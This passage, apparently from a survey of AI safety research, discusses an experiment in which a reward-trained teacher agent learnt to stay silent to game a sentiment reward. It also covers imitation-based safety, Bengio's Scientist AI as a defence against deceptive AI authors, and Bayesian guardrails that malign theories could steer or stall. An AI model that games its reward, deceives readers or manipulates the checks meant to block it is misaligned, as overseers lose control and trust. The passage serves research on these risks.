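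Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The agent had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for each conversation. It learnt to say nothing, because the student answered silence with silence, which the scoring system rated as neutral. Switching to silence used most of the budget, and staying silent used little more. With the larger budget, silence took up a greater share of longer conversations. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's transcripts above the agent's 85% of the time with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger one.

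A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The experiment supports the claim that training for reward can amplify simple behaviour that people would hardly ever engage in, but it doesn't show that an advanced agent would find a catastrophic policy in this way.

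Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose measuring divergence from the cautious online imitator instead. As long as that imitator keeps the true model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person would. A system that stays within a given distance of the imitator therefore stays within the same distance of the person. If no action would keep it within that distance, the system asks for help. The researchers couldn't test this proposal because nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator.

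### Whether plain imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation is probably safe because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very poorly, and advanced learners should imitate people well.

Another worry is that part of the predictor could have its own goals. Good prediction may require a component that decides what to think about, and this component might seize outside resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have only ever had visible effects inside the computation. A model of its actions that includes only those effects is simpler and works just as well, so the component should never learn that it could affect the outside world.

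This is compatible with the 2024 result. An imitator that assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a catastrophic plan will rarely carry it out, whereas a system trained for reward may search for that plan. This is less reassuring for a learner that imitates people who have AI help, because it is no longer imitating ordinary people. The historical record also provides little evidence about what people would do with powers that nobody has had.

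### Treating text as evidence

Online imitation still copies a person's actions. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors proposed a system called Scientist AI, which is meant to explain the world without acting in it or pleasing anyone. Its world model produces theories to explain data, and a separate component uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. When the data include a sentence, the system treats it as a fact that someone wrote the sentence, not that it is true.

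Suppose a builder writes that a bridge is safe, and would have written this whether or not it was. The statement shouldn't change the probability that the bridge is safe. Now suppose an independent inspector would call a safe bridge safe 95% of the time and an unsafe one safe 10% of the time. If the probability was 50% before, the inspector calling the bridge safe raises it to about 90%. A model asked to continue the builder's web page would generate the same statement whether or not the bridge was safe, because the builder would write it in both cases.

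Scientist AI would still contain simulated agents, because a good theory of why a deceptive AI wrote a paper has to represent that AI and its goals. But the system would answer "Is this alignment plan safe?" with its own estimate rather than the deceptive AI's next paragraph. This deals with the deceptive author more directly than conditioning does. It offers less protection against simulators in the prior, because their theory could include false claims about the bridge itself. Users could also bring the deceptive author back by asking what the paper would say next and then following the predicted advice.

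Bengio and his co-authors also want to use such a system as a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other AIs. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers how a guardrail could remain cautious when its theories disagree. The correct theory may be in the minority, so the guardrail can use the highest probability of harm predicted by any sufficiently plausible theory rather than follow the majority.

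Suppose three theories have weights of 80%, 15% and 5%, and predict a 0.1%, 2% and 30% chance that an action causes harm. The weighted average is about 1.9%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action. The cautious guardrail would use the 30% estimate and block it. If the third theory is true, blocking the action avoids a 30% chance of harm.

While the true theory remains under consideration, a malign theory can't get a plan past this guardrail if the true theory predicts too much harm from it, but it can block safe plans by exaggerating their harm. If it predicted disaster for every plan except one, it would block all the others, and the remaining plan would still have to pass the true theory's test. A malign theory could therefore determine which acceptably safe plan is approved, or bring the system to a halt. The online imitator's protection also depends on keeping the true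 theory, and Kosoy's objection about margins applies here too.
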